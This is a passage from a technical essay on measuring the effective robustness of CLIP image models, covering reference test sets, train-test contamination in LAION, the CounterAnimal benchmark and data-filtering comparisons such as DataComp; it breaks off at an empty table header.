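But the method requires a reference test set from model C's training distribution, and neither test set came from it. If a researcher replaced test set B with one drawn from model C's data and fitted a new plane to models trained on A, on C's data and on mixtures of the two, model C would score zero too. So in this simplified setting, a model always scores zero when the method is followed exactly, and a positive score is a sign that a reference test set has missed part of the training data.

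LAION could be a real case. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Shi's team measured the LAION models at an average of 1.10 points below the plane on ImageNet-Sketch, although one might expect them to score above it if LAION's labelled test set contained few drawings. The test set may contain enough drawings for accuracy on it to reflect an ability to recognise them, in which case the correction has removed part of the ability that ImageNet-Sketch is supposed to test. Counting the drawings among the 20,400 LAION test images would help to settle this.

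### The reply: predictability is the point

The best defence of the measure is that it was meant to show whether a model does better on unfamiliar images than its performance on familiar ones would predict, not to estimate the total effect of training data. Shi and colleagues say that a high R² means the reference accuracies predict shifted accuracy well, "and thus the evaluated models have similar effective robustness". For that purpose, a difference that the reference accuracies can predict should not count. Smit's team makes the corresponding point about epidemiology, that an adjustment is a mistake only relative to the quantity someone wants to estimate.

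There is also a good reason to leave out model B's advantage in the example. Its training data lies 10 degrees from the shifted test set, while model A's lies 50 degrees away. Model B therefore has an easier task, and it might do no better than model A on a shift in another direction. Someone who wants to know whether web training teaches a general ability to handle unfamiliar images should not count closeness to one test set. But a score of zero is misleading for someone choosing a dataset for images like the shifted ones, because that closeness is relevant to their choice.

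The results for models left out of the fit support the claim about predictability. Adding the second reference reduced the average prediction error for all eight groups, although it increased the error in four of the 32 combinations of group and test set. The largest improvement was for the OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, whose average error fell from 22.59 points to 2.63. For CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet after YFCC pretraining, the average error fell only from 2.44 to 2.23.

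This doesn't answer the objection about dataset differences, because all eight groups had trained on the same sources as the models in the fit. If the weight on LAION accuracy partly reflects a benefit of training on LAION, a new LAION model should get that benefit too, so the prediction should still be good. A more informative test would use models trained on a third source, such as the CLIP models that Nguyen and colleagues trained on image-text pairs from Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and other sources. If such models fell on the plane for ImageNet and YFCC, the two accuracies would seem to measure something general about a model. If they fell well off it, the plane would apply mainly to those two datasets.

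Researchers could run a simpler check, without training new models, by replacing LAION accuracy in the regression with the fraction of each model's training images that came from LAION. If this fraction improved the fit about as much as LAION accuracy did, LAION accuracy might mostly indicate which data a model was trained on. Shi's team did not report such a regression.

### Comparing each model with its own test set

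One way to avoid over-control is to compare each model's accuracy on the shifted test set only with its accuracy on a test set from its own training distribution. In the first example, model A's probit accuracy on the shifted test set is 64% of that on its own test set, and model B's is 98%. This measure reflects the ten-point difference that the plane does not show.

A weakness of comparing each model with its own test set is that the two test sets may not be equally hard. Suppose the signal in test set B is 20% weaker. Model B's score on its own test set drops from 84.1% to 78.8%, while its score on the shifted set stays at 83.8%. The model then appears to keep 123% of its probit accuracy, although it hasn't changed. This problem is serious here because the automatic YFCC and LAION labels contain errors, but the plane can compensate for much of it through its weights.

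So neither measure is enough on its own when the training data differs. A comparison of datasets should also report accuracy on the shifted test set for models with the same architecture and number of training images.

### Rankings of models with the same training data

Models trained on the same dataset do not differ in data source, so their reference accuracies cannot reveal such a difference. Shi's team compared how the line and the plane rank the models within each such group. The line used the group's own dataset as its single reference, so for the LAION models it used LAION accuracy, not ImageNet accuracy. The table shows Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that the two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

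| Models ranked | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models, YFCC as second reference | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| YFCC models | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet models, LAION as second reference | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| LAION models | −0.49 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 0.65 |

Fourteen LAION models make 91 pairs. On ImageNet-R, a τ of 0.65 means the methods ranked 75 pairs in the same order and 16 in opposite orders. On ImageNet-V2, a τ of −0.49 means they agreed on only 23 pairs and disagreed on 68. In the CIFAR comparison, τ ranged from 0.67 to 0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet models it was only 0.17 on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.15 on CIFAR-10.2.

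The reversal on ImageNet-V2 probably occurs because ImageNet-V2 is a replica of ImageNet. Among LAION models with equal LAION accuracy, those that do better on ImageNet should also do better on its replica. Measured against the line, this advantage counts as robustness. The plane removes it by controlling for ImageNet accuracy. The plane is then ranking models that are nearly tied, since the LAION models' corrected scores on ImageNet-V2 had a standard deviation of only 0.57 points.

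The low correlations matter more for someone comparing training methods. If a new way of training on LAION left LAION accuracy unchanged but improved accuracy on both ImageNet and sketches, the line, with LAION as the reference, would show a gain in effective robustness on sketches. The plane could show a smaller gain or none, because the higher ImageNet accuracy can also raise the predicted sketch accuracy. When every model has the same training data, there is no mismatch for a second reference to correct, so the line is the better main measure. This fits the advice of Shi and colleagues to use the plane only as a supplement.

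### Private data and more than two datasets

Outsiders can't build a matching reference test set for a model whose training data is private. Nguyen and colleagues named six image-text models whose developers had kept the data internal: BASIC, Flamingo, DALL-E, Florence, ALIGN and OpenAI's CLIP. An outsider could still place such a model on a plane fitted to public datasets, but the result would be hard to interpret. Model C's 7.4 points came entirely from its training data, but if that data were private, outsiders could not tell whether the score reflected a better training method or a large number of drawings.

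The main obstacle to comparing more than two datasets at once is the number of models needed. Nguyen's team used six web sources, which form 15 pairs. Training about 55 mixture models for each pair, as Shi's team did, would mean training more than 800 models, although a less thorough design might be enough.

Nguyen's team averaged the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model and found that the combination followed the same line as one model trained on an equal mixture of the two sources. Averaging the outputs of existing models in different proportions might therefore replace much of the extra training. However, the team used ImageNet as the only reference, so someone would first need to check that the averaged models also fall on the plane.

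The corrected averages for the YFCC and LAION models come from different planes and different sets of classes, so they cannot show which source gives more robustness. A joint baseline for both sources would make the values comparable, but it would also strengthen the objection that the method controls for too much. Each added reference gives the regression more information about the training data, which makes it more likely to absorb a real difference in robustness.

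### When there is no trend to control for

The plane also depends on a reliable trend among models that share the same training data. If the scatter in a pooled plot comes from several groups following different lines, a second reference can remove most of it, as it did for LAION models on ImageNet-R. It can do little when models with the same training data scatter widely, as they did when Miller and colleagues tested models on microscope slides from a new hospital.

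Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the trend can even reverse, so that models with higher accuracy under shift sometimes have lower reference accuracy. They warned that studies which select models by reference accuracy will then miss the models that perform best under shift. A baseline fitted only to the selected models could look reliable because the models that contradict it are absent.

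In chemistry, the trend can break down among the strongest models. *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark for predicting the properties of molecules, found that models that scored poorly on familiar molecules also scored poorly on unfamiliar ones, but that scoring well on familiar molecules did not guarantee scoring well on unfamiliar ones. Across all tasks, the distance correlation between the two scores, which is 0 for unrelated quantities and at most 1, was 0.47. For two properties, including the dipole moment, a statistical test found no significant relationship. Subtracting a predicted score would mean little in this setting, because the prediction is most uncertain for the strongest models, which people would most want to compare.

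Later papers that use effective robustness have generally kept a single reference. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) compares pretrained models with a line fitted to models trained from scratch on the reference dataset, after confirming in each experiment that the linear trend is strong. A single reference suits its study of the effect of pretraining, because a second reference drawn from the pretraining data could remove part of that effect.

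A high R² is a useful check but not a sufficient one. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) links training on uncurated text embeddings, which represent table entries as lists of numbers, to spurious predictions of performance under shift. R² also tends to be higher when the models cover a wide range of accuracies, even if individual predictions are poor. For ImageNet and LAION models on ObjectNet, the plane had an R² of 0.906, but its predictions were off by an average of 2.38 points. That error is larger than the average corrected score of any of the three groups of models in the fit, the highest of which was 1.77 points. In the reviews of the original 2020 proposal published by NeurIPS (2020), a machine-learning conference, one reviewer accepted the case for controlling for accuracy but doubted that a predictor fitted to hundreds of models was the best way to do it.

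## Whether the shifted test sets are still unfamiliar to web-trained models

A second reference test set can correct the predicted accuracy, but the measured accuracy can also mislead if a model has trained on similar images. Renditions, such as drawings and paintings, are rare in ImageNet but common on the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* estimates that they make up 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet's training images, or about 5,000 to 15,000 pictures. In LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M with duplicates and near-duplicates removed, the estimate is 7.9% to 13.9%, or 16 to 28 million pictures.

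The paper distinguishes two ways training data can overlap with a test set. Sample contamination means the training data contains test images or near-copies of them. Domain contamination means it contains images in the same style as the test images, even if none is a copy. For example, a training sketch of a cat may teach a model what sketches look like, even though it doesn't reveal the label of a test sketch of a dog.

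Neither kind is a problem under the test-pair reading, which depends only on the two accuracies. But to use CLIP's scores on sketches as evidence that it handles unfamiliar images, one has to rule out both.

### Removing the closest images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues investigated close matches in 2023, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They used a CLIP model to convert each image into a list of numbers and compared images by the angle between their lists. A LAION-trained CLIP model correctly classified 35% of the test sketches that had no similar image in LAION, and up to 69% of those with near-copies there. This correlation alone does not show that the matches helped, because sketches with many lookalikes online may simply be typical and easy. The team therefore removed the matches and trained new models:

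1. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
2. They removed every image in LAION-200M that was more similar to the test image than this ImageNet image was.
3. They added ImageNet's training images, with captions such as "a photo of a dog", and trained CLIP from scratch.

The test images then had equally close matches in both training sets. The table gives accuracy on each test set before and after the team removed that test set's closest matches.

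| Test set | LAION images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.27 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |

The model trained without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch scored 68.3% on ImageNet. At that accuracy, the line for ImageNet models predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, but the model still scored about 31 points higher. The team concluded that close matches explain little of CLIP's performance, and that CLIP learns more general features from the scale and diversity of its data.

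The 14% prediction uses only ImageNet as a reference. Adding a LAION reference removed the OpenCLIP models' advantage on these sketches, so the same correction might remove most of the 31 points. But a low ImageNet score probably does not explain the whole gap. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 scored 77.2% on ImageNet, nine points more than the CLIP model, but only 27.6% on the sketches. Even if CLIP's predicted sketch accuracy were raised to 27.6%, its actual accuracy would still be 17 points higher.

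The added ImageNet pictures also complicate the comparison. They made up less than 1% of the training data but raised accuracy on ImageNet from 62.1% to 68.7%, while accuracy on sketches rose only from 48.6% to 50.2%. The higher ImageNet accuracy raised the predicted accuracy on sketches, which made CLIP look less robust than it would have without the added pictures. Removing close matches lowered accuracy on sketches by almost the same amount with or without the ImageNet pictures. Without them, it fell from 48.6% to 43.2%.

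Near-copies can also affect the reference test set. ImageNet's training set has near-copies of 1,336 of the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs, while LAION-400M has near-copies of 70. Even if the copies led a model with 76% accuracy to classify all 1,336 correctly, its reference accuracy would rise by only about 0.6 points.

### Removing a whole style

The 2023 experiment removed training images that were too similar to a test sketch, but did not limit the number of drawings in the training data. The team acknowledged that after removing sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, sketches of other animals and objects remained. They did not settle whether CLIP could combine these with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketched dog.

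Many drawings remained. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by much of the same group, examined the version of LAION-200M from which the team had removed close matches to all six of its test sets. At least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were clearly renditions. There were about 16 million before the filtering, so it removed only about a quarter of them.

The new study removed the style itself. An annotator labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. The researchers trained classifiers on these labels and accepted only their most confident decisions, which produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They left out the other 64% of LAION-200M as uncertain.

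The researchers also cleaned the test sets, which were less uniform than their names suggest. In ImageNet-R, for example, only 53% of the images passed the strict check for renditions, and about 4% were clearly natural images.

They then trained CLIP models on three collections of the same size. The table gives average accuracy on five cleaned test sets of natural images and seven cleaned test sets of renditions.

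| Training data, 57 million images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was slightly better on natural images than the one trained on the random sample, but less than half as accurate on renditions. At smaller scales, from 4 million to 57 million training images, models trained on LAION-Natural were about 40% as accurate as models trained on random samples on most rendition test sets.

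Effective robustness showed the same pattern. On natural photographs, models trained on LAION-Natural matched those trained on all of LAION-200M, but on renditions they were much closer to the ImageNet line. The researchers used ImageNet as the only reference, but both groups of models had trained on web data, so a mismatch with ImageNet is unlikely to explain the large difference between them on renditions.

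### Why this changes the reading of the first experiment

The 2023 conclusion depends on the assumption that sketches are equally unfamiliar to models trained on two datasets if each dataset's closest matches to the test sketches are equally similar. But a model trained on the reduced LAION data could learn what dogs look like from photographs and how sketches represent objects from millions of drawings of other things. An ImageNet model had only a few thousand renditions to learn from. CLIP's 31-point lead is therefore poor evidence that it generalises better to a style it has not seen.

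Removing the close matches lowered accuracy on sketches by only about five points, so CLIP's high score does not come mainly from near-copies. Removing the whole style lowered accuracy far more, which suggests that domain contamination matters more than sample contamination for these test sets.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* calls CLIP's performance an "illusion" of generalisation, which seems too strong. To recognise a sketched dog after seeing only photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, a model must combine what it has learned. This is harder than memorising but easier than coping with an entirely new style, and ImageNet models had little opportunity to combine what they had learned in this way.

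Training on photographs also helps somewhat with renditions. In experiments that added renditions to sets of natural images, models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

The experiment has two main weaknesses. The researchers did not control which objects appear in each collection, so LAION-Rendition might have helped partly by showing more of the tested objects. And on a separate labelled test set, only 95% of the images the filter accepted as natural were labelled natural, so LAION-Natural may still contain some renditions. If so, even 17.8% somewhat overstates what CLIP can do without having seen the style.

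### A test set built from CLIP's mistakes

Researchers designed the usual shifted test sets, such as ImageNet-A, to challenge ImageNet models. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces a test set built around CLIP's mistakes. The paper focuses on spurious features, which often appear with a class without being part of it, such as the snow behind a polar bear.

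To build this test set, CounterAnimal, they collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife observations. They discarded unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the hard group. CounterAnimal covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

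Wang's team chose the groups using a CLIP model that correctly classified 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. Across all animals, its accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy group to 37.0% on the hard group. That 30-point drop exaggerates the model's weakness, because the team chose the groups to make the drop large. The other 27 CLIP models lost between 6.6 and 24.2 points, and 15 ImageNet models lost between 7.7 and 20.3.

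These ranges overlap, and more accurate models tend to have smaller drops, so comparing models with similar accuracy on the easy group is more informative. The table compares two such pairs. It also includes CounterAnimal-I, a second test set that Wang's team built in the same way, except that they used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the groups. DataComp-1B is a filtered collection of web images.

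| Model and training data | CounterAnimal, easy | CounterAnimal, hard | CounterAnimal-I, easy | CounterAnimal-I, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 73.7% | 53.2% |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% | 73.8% | 46.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 88.6% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 74.5% |

On CounterAnimal's hard group, VGG-11 is 4.0 points ahead of the CLIP model with the same accuracy on the easy group, but on CounterAnimal-I it is 6.6 points behind. The stronger pair of models shows the same reversal, with smaller gaps. Changing the model used to select the photographs can therefore reverse the comparison, as can changing the reference test set.

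The selection also overfitted to the wording of the prompt. When Wang's team replaced its single prompt with OpenAI's set of 80, the drop in accuracy from the easy group to the hard group shrank from 30.2 points to 23.5 for the CLIP model used to choose the groups. But OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, which was trained on different data, also did worse on the hard group, scoring 70.3% compared with 85.4% on the easy one. An ImageNet classifier with a similar score on the easy group, 85.0%, scored 75.0% on the hard group.

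Wang and colleagues argue that the hard backgrounds are rare in CLIP's training data. They searched a larger version of LAION for each animal, took the 100 closest results and counted the backgrounds in the usable photographs. For polar bears, they found 17 on snow and one on grass. Other animals did not fit this pattern. For the brambling, a small finch, they found nine photographs with the easy background, grass, and 17 with the hard one, sky.

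They also tested whether captions that mention the background make a model less dependent on it. They created images in which each of nine classes usually appeared with a particular colour, then fine-tuned CLIP with captions that named either the object alone or both the object and the colour. Neither kind of caption made the model meaningfully more robust to new colour combinations than ordinary fine-tuning did. This counts against the idea that richer captions protect a model from spurious features, at least during fine-tuning.

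### Whether backgrounds explain the gap

CounterAnimal's easy and hard photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. The easy flamingos are in water and the hard ones are against the sky, so the hard group probably contains more birds in flight. A model could do worse on the hard photographs because of the birds' pose.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested whether backgrounds cause the gap between the two groups of photographs. They used a segmentation model to outline the animal, replaced everything else with grey and enlarged the animal. If backgrounds caused the whole gap, it should have disappeared. The gap shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5 for a large CLIP model but barely changed for a few other CLIP models. Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that the hard photographs may be more difficult for other reasons.

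A second test used AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that also takes an outline of the object, and the gap shrank only from 17.0 points to 15.2. This is weaker evidence against backgrounds as the cause, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background as input. In the first test, enlarging the animal could itself have reduced the gap, so the 6.5-point improvement may not be entirely due to the missing background.

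Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined which parts of a picture CLIP relied on when it made a mistake. They hid groups of image patches, measured how much each group contributed to CLIP's prediction, and checked whether the important patches were on the animal or the background. CLIP got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but the share of background-driven mistakes was almost the same for both, at 6.2% and 7.3%. In most mistakes, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

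By this count, backgrounds account for only one or two points of the 14.5-point gap. However, the method could miss cases where CLIP relies mainly on the animal but the background determines which of two similar species it predicts.

Agarwal and colleagues' other results suggest that backgrounds do matter to CLIP. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings, and CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. Flaws introduced by the editing may have caused part of this drop. The experiment did not include ImageNet classifiers, so it cannot show whether they depend on backgrounds more or less than CLIP does.

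*From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP was more robust to spurious visual features than linear classifiers were, but much less robust to class names with several meanings and to text inside images. CounterAnimal therefore does not establish that CLIP is generally more vulnerable to spurious features. Researchers still use CounterAnimal to test background reliance, as *SwordBench* (2026) does.

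The criticism affects the explanation of CounterAnimal's results more than the comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models. The ImageNet models were tested on the same hard photographs, so a general difference in difficulty would have lowered their scores too. The comparison is still good evidence that CLIP models share some weaknesses that are milder in ImageNet models, even if background reliance is only one of them.

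### What a score of zero means on these test sets

Close matches in the training data could make a corrected score of about zero, like the average for Shi's LAION models, too high on sketches. Removing them lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on sketches but only 0.3 on ImageNet. If accuracy on the LAION reference also stayed about the same, the predicted accuracy on sketches would hardly change, and a model with a score of zero would fall to about −5. The drop might be different for the LAION models in Shi's fit, which trained on far fewer images. Removing close matches made almost no difference on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, so a score of zero on those test sets should not depend on them.

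Domain contamination changes what the score measures. A score of zero on ImageNet-Sketch describes an ImageNet model's performance on a style that is nearly new to it, but a LAION model's performance on a style it has seen many times. Equal scores therefore do not show that the two kinds of model would perform equally well on a style neither had seen.

If the LAION reference test set has the same proportion of renditions as LAION-200M, between 1,600 and 2,800 of its 20,400 images are renditions. That many renditions would support the suspicion that the correction removes part of the ability ImageNet-Sketch is meant to test. The actual number could differ because Shi's team chose images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class.

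A fairer test would be to train models on LAION-Natural and use only natural images in the LAION reference test set. A positive score on sketches would then suggest that training on web photographs helps a model classify sketches more than training on ImageNet photographs does. A large advantage is unlikely because, in existing results, models trained on LAION-Natural were fairly close to the ImageNet line on renditions even when ImageNet was the only reference.

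Scores on photographs are easier to interpret. Mayilvahanan's team found no near-copies of ObjectNet images in either LAION-400M or ImageNet, and no significant difference in how similar the two training sets were to ObjectNet. But they measured similarity to the nearest training image, and the experiments on sketches showed that this can miss domain contamination. LAION may still contain more photographs from unusual angles than ImageNet does, and unusual angles are one of the things ObjectNet tests.

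An average effective robustness of zero on the four usual test sets is also weak evidence about shifts that are particularly hard for web-trained models. CLIP models could average zero on those test sets and still be less accurate than predicted on CounterAnimal. Wang and colleagues measured effective robustness only against the easy group of photographs, which they had selected using CLIP's accuracy. A corrected comparison would need ImageNet and LAION reference photographs of the same 45 animals. Choosing the hard photographs by how rare their backgrounds are in both training sets would also be fairer, because the selection wouldn't depend on either group of models' mistakes.

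## Comparing pretraining sources and filters

Building a training set for a CLIP model involves choosing which sites to collect from and which image-text pairs to discard. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues used effective robustness to compare such choices. Effective robustness usually doesn't change with the number of training images or the training settings, so a difference between two datasets should come from their content. But when ImageNet is the only reference, choosing data by effective robustness may favor low ImageNet accuracy.

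### Six sources with ImageNet as the reference

Nguyen's team trained CLIP models on data from six web sources. For each source, they varied the amount of data and training length, then plotted accuracy on four shifted test sets against ImageNet accuracy. The table's last column lists the test sets on which a source's line was clearly above the others.

| Dataset | Origin | Pairs, millions | Stood out on |
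|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 | none |
| LAION | Common Crawl | 15.5 | ImageNet-R |
| CC12M (Conceptual Captions) | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 11.9 | ObjectNet |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 | none |
| Shutterstock | Stock-photo site | 15.5 | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |

On ImageNet-V2, models trained on all six sources fell on the same line. On the other three test sets the lines differed, and no source produced the most robust models on all three. Careful curation did not guarantee robustness, since models trained on Wikipedia were not consistently more robust than models trained on sources with minimal filtering. Models trained on a mixture of sources fell between the lines of those sources.

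Models from different sources fall on the same line on ImageNet-V2, as the slope formula predicts for a near-replica of the reference. This makes ImageNet-V2 a poor test for telling sources apart.

Image style probably explains part of the other results. Several of the random Shutterstock examples that Nguyen and colleagues printed are vector illustrations, while RedCaps comes from 350 hand-picked Reddit forums that mostly contain photographs. In the controlled mixtures of Kempf and colleagues, adding clip art or paintings to the training data helped considerably with unfamiliar classes of sketches, whereas infographics and very quick drawings helped little or slightly hurt. Stock illustrations could help in the same way, but this is a guess because nobody counted the drawings in the six sources.

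### Which rankings survive a change of reference

The slope formula shows which of these findings depend on ImageNet. For two sources A and B and a shifted test set t, dividing one slope by the other gives

slope of A / slope of B = (cos(t, A) / cos(t, B)) · (cos(reference, B) / cos(reference, A))

The second factor contains the reference but not the shifted test set, so changing the reference multiplies the ratio by the same number on every shifted test set.

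Suppose Shutterstock's slope is 1.2 times that of RedCaps on sketches and 0.9 times on ObjectNet. If a new reference multiplied both ratios by 0.8, they would become 0.96 and 0.72, and RedCaps would lead on both test sets. If it multiplied them by 1.2, they would become 1.44 and 1.08, and Shutterstock would lead on both. Which source leads overall depends on the reference, but Shutterstock does relatively better on sketches than on ObjectNet in every case.

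That contrast between Shutterstock and RedCaps is the most trustworthy part of the six-source comparison. At least in the linear model, a mismatch with ImageNet affects a source equally on all test sets, so it cannot produce the contrast. The mismatch could, however, contribute to LAION's apparent robustness advantage over YFCC on ImageNet-R. LAION's line could be higher because its data resembles renditions more, resembles ImageNet less, or both.

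Shi and colleagues corrected the scores of only these two sources and used a separate plane for each, so the corrected values cannot show which is more robust.

A correction covering all six sources would need a labelled test set from each, and a seventh if the comparison included ImageNet classifiers. With that many test sets, probably few classes would appear in all of them, particularly since the Wikipedia dataset has only 5 million pairs and may not contain enough examples of each class. The comparison on ObjectNet might then have very few classes left.

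The regression could also be unstable, since models that do well on Flickr photographs probably do well on Reddit photographs too. Later studies of filters have mostly used raw accuracy on a standard set of tests.

Raw accuracy has another advantage for choosing a source, because effective robustness doesn't measure how quickly a model learns from the data. Someone with a fixed budget needs to know how accurate the model will be for that budget. Nguyen and colleagues found that LAION and CC12M had similar effective robustness on all four test sets but behaved differently when the models trained on only a few million pairs.

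### Filtering with an existing CLIP model

Most captions on the web describe their images badly or not at all. To filter out poor matches, LAION used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to embed each image and its caption, then removed every pair whose embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.3. It was not obvious that this would produce good training data, since the filter could pass on the CLIP model's weaknesses.

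Nguyen and colleagues offered a theoretical reason why filtering with a robust model can make the new model more robust. The argument behind their Theorem 3 uses the same linear model as before:

1. Each training example has a label of +1 or −1. Multiplying the example by its label puts all the examples in one round cloud, centred on the direction of the training data.
2. The filter keeps an example with a probability that never falls as its agreement with the pretrained model increases.
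3. Because the cloud is round, filtering does not change the average at right angles to the pretrained model's direction. It only moves the average along that direction.
4. The filtered data therefore points, on average, in the original training direction plus a positive multiple of the pretrained model's direction.
5. A mixture of two datasets has the same form, and the slope for a mixture lies between the slopes for its parts.

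If the pretrained model has a steeper slope than a model trained on the unfiltered data, and neither slope exceeds one, filtering the data raises the slope of a model trained on it, but not above the pretrained model's slope.

The theorem applies to LAION only if OpenAI's CLIP has a steeper slope than a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl data, which Nguyen and colleagues said had yet to be shown. Their theorem also measures robustness against a single reference. If the pretrained model's slope is steep because its training data is unlike ImageNet, the filter may raise the new model's slope partly by making its data less like ImageNet too.

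### Filtering for images that resemble ImageNet

A filter can also select images because they look like ImageNet's. Suppose the training data lies at an angle θ from ImageNet, the shifted test set lies at an angle φ on the same side, and all three directions are in one plane. The slope formula then becomes

slope = (s_shifted / s_reference) · (cos φ + sin φ · tan θ)

Making the training data more like ImageNet reduces θ and therefore tan θ, so the slope falls whether accuracy on the shifted test set rises, falls or stays the same.

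For example, let the shifted test set lie 30 degrees from ImageNet with a signal 30% weaker, and let k equal 1. A filter moves the training data from 40 degrees to 20 degrees from ImageNet, so the data is 10 degrees from the shifted test set both before and after filtering. The last column is measured from the line for models trained on ImageNet.

| Training data | ImageNet | Shifted test set | Effective robustness |
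|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 77.8% | 75.5% | 7.6 points |
| After filtering | 82.6% | 75.5% | 3.9 points |

The filtered model has half the effective robustness of the unfiltered one, but this is no reason to prefer the unfiltered data, because the filtered model is more accurate on ImageNet and equally accurate on the shifted images.

### What the DataComp filters did

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark that can test this prediction. It provides 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, with near-copies of the test images removed, and fixes the training code and the amount of computation, so participants change only the choice of pairs. The benchmark comes in four sizes and scores each trained model on 38 tasks, including ImageNet and six shifted test sets (the usual four plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O).

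Three of the filters were simple. The text filter kept English captions containing ImageNet class names. The image filter sorted the pictures into 100,000 groups by similarity and kept the groups closest to ImageNet's training images. The CLIP filter kept the 30% of pairs whose image and caption matched best.

The table gives results for the pools of 128 million and 1.28 billion pairs. Distances are measured from a logit line fitted here to the three models trained on the unfiltered pools of 128 million, 1.28 billion and 12.8 billion pairs. The line has w ≈ 0.87 and b ≈ −0.37.

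| Filter | 128M pool: ImageNet | Shifted average | Distance, points | 1.28B pool: ImageNet | Shifted average | Distance, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 15.2% | −0.1 | 45.9% | 37.8% | 0.4 |
| Text | 25.5% | 21.5% | 0.1 | 56.1% | 46.5% | 0.4 |
| Image | 26.8% | 21.3% | −1.1 | 57.2% | 45.4% | −1.7 |
| LAION-2B rules | 23.0% | 19.8% | 0.3 | 55.3% | 45.3% | −0.1 |
| CLIP | 27.3% | 23.0% | 0.2 | 57.8% | 47.4% | −0.2 |
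| Image and CLIP | 29.7% | 23.9% | −0.7 | 63.1% | 50.8% | −1.6 |

Models trained on data from the two filters that selected ImageNet-like images fell below the line in both pools, as the formula predicts. Models from the other filters stayed within half a point of it. The text filter's model was less accurate than the image filter's on ImageNet but more accurate on the shifted test sets. The effects are small, and a line through three models is a rough baseline, but the direction is consistent.

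The CLIP filter made models much more accurate but did not move them noticeably off the line. This gives little support to the idea that filtering with a robust model raises the slope, although gains on some of the six test sets could cancel out losses on others in the average.

Every filter gave higher accuracy on the shifted test sets than no filtering. In the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs, combining the image and CLIP filters gave 79.2% on ImageNet and 67.9% on the shifted test sets, while the CLIP filter alone gave 76.4% and 65.5%. The model trained with the combined filter, which produced the DataComp-1B dataset, was slightly further below the line but more accurate on both ImageNet and the shifted test sets.

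Gadre and colleagues also reported that CLIP models trained on their data were more robust than the ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested. This comparison has the same bias as the earlier ones because it uses ImageNet as the reference. Comparisons among their own filters are less affected by this bias because all the data comes from one pool, but the image filter shows that selection alone can recreate a mismatch.

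### A filter that costs accuracy on drawings

An average over six test sets can also hide a real loss. *InfCLIP* (Ki and Chung, 2026) reported each test set separately for CLIP models trained on parts of CC12M. Every model trained for the same number of steps, and the accuracies are averages over three runs. One filter ranked images by their similarity to ImageNet images, and another ranked image-caption pairs by how well the caption matched the image. The paper's own method, also called InfCLIP, estimates how much each pair would help with a chosen target, here ImageNet. It combines how well the caption matches the image, how closely the image and text resemble the target, and how distinctive the pair is.

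| Part of CC12M used | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
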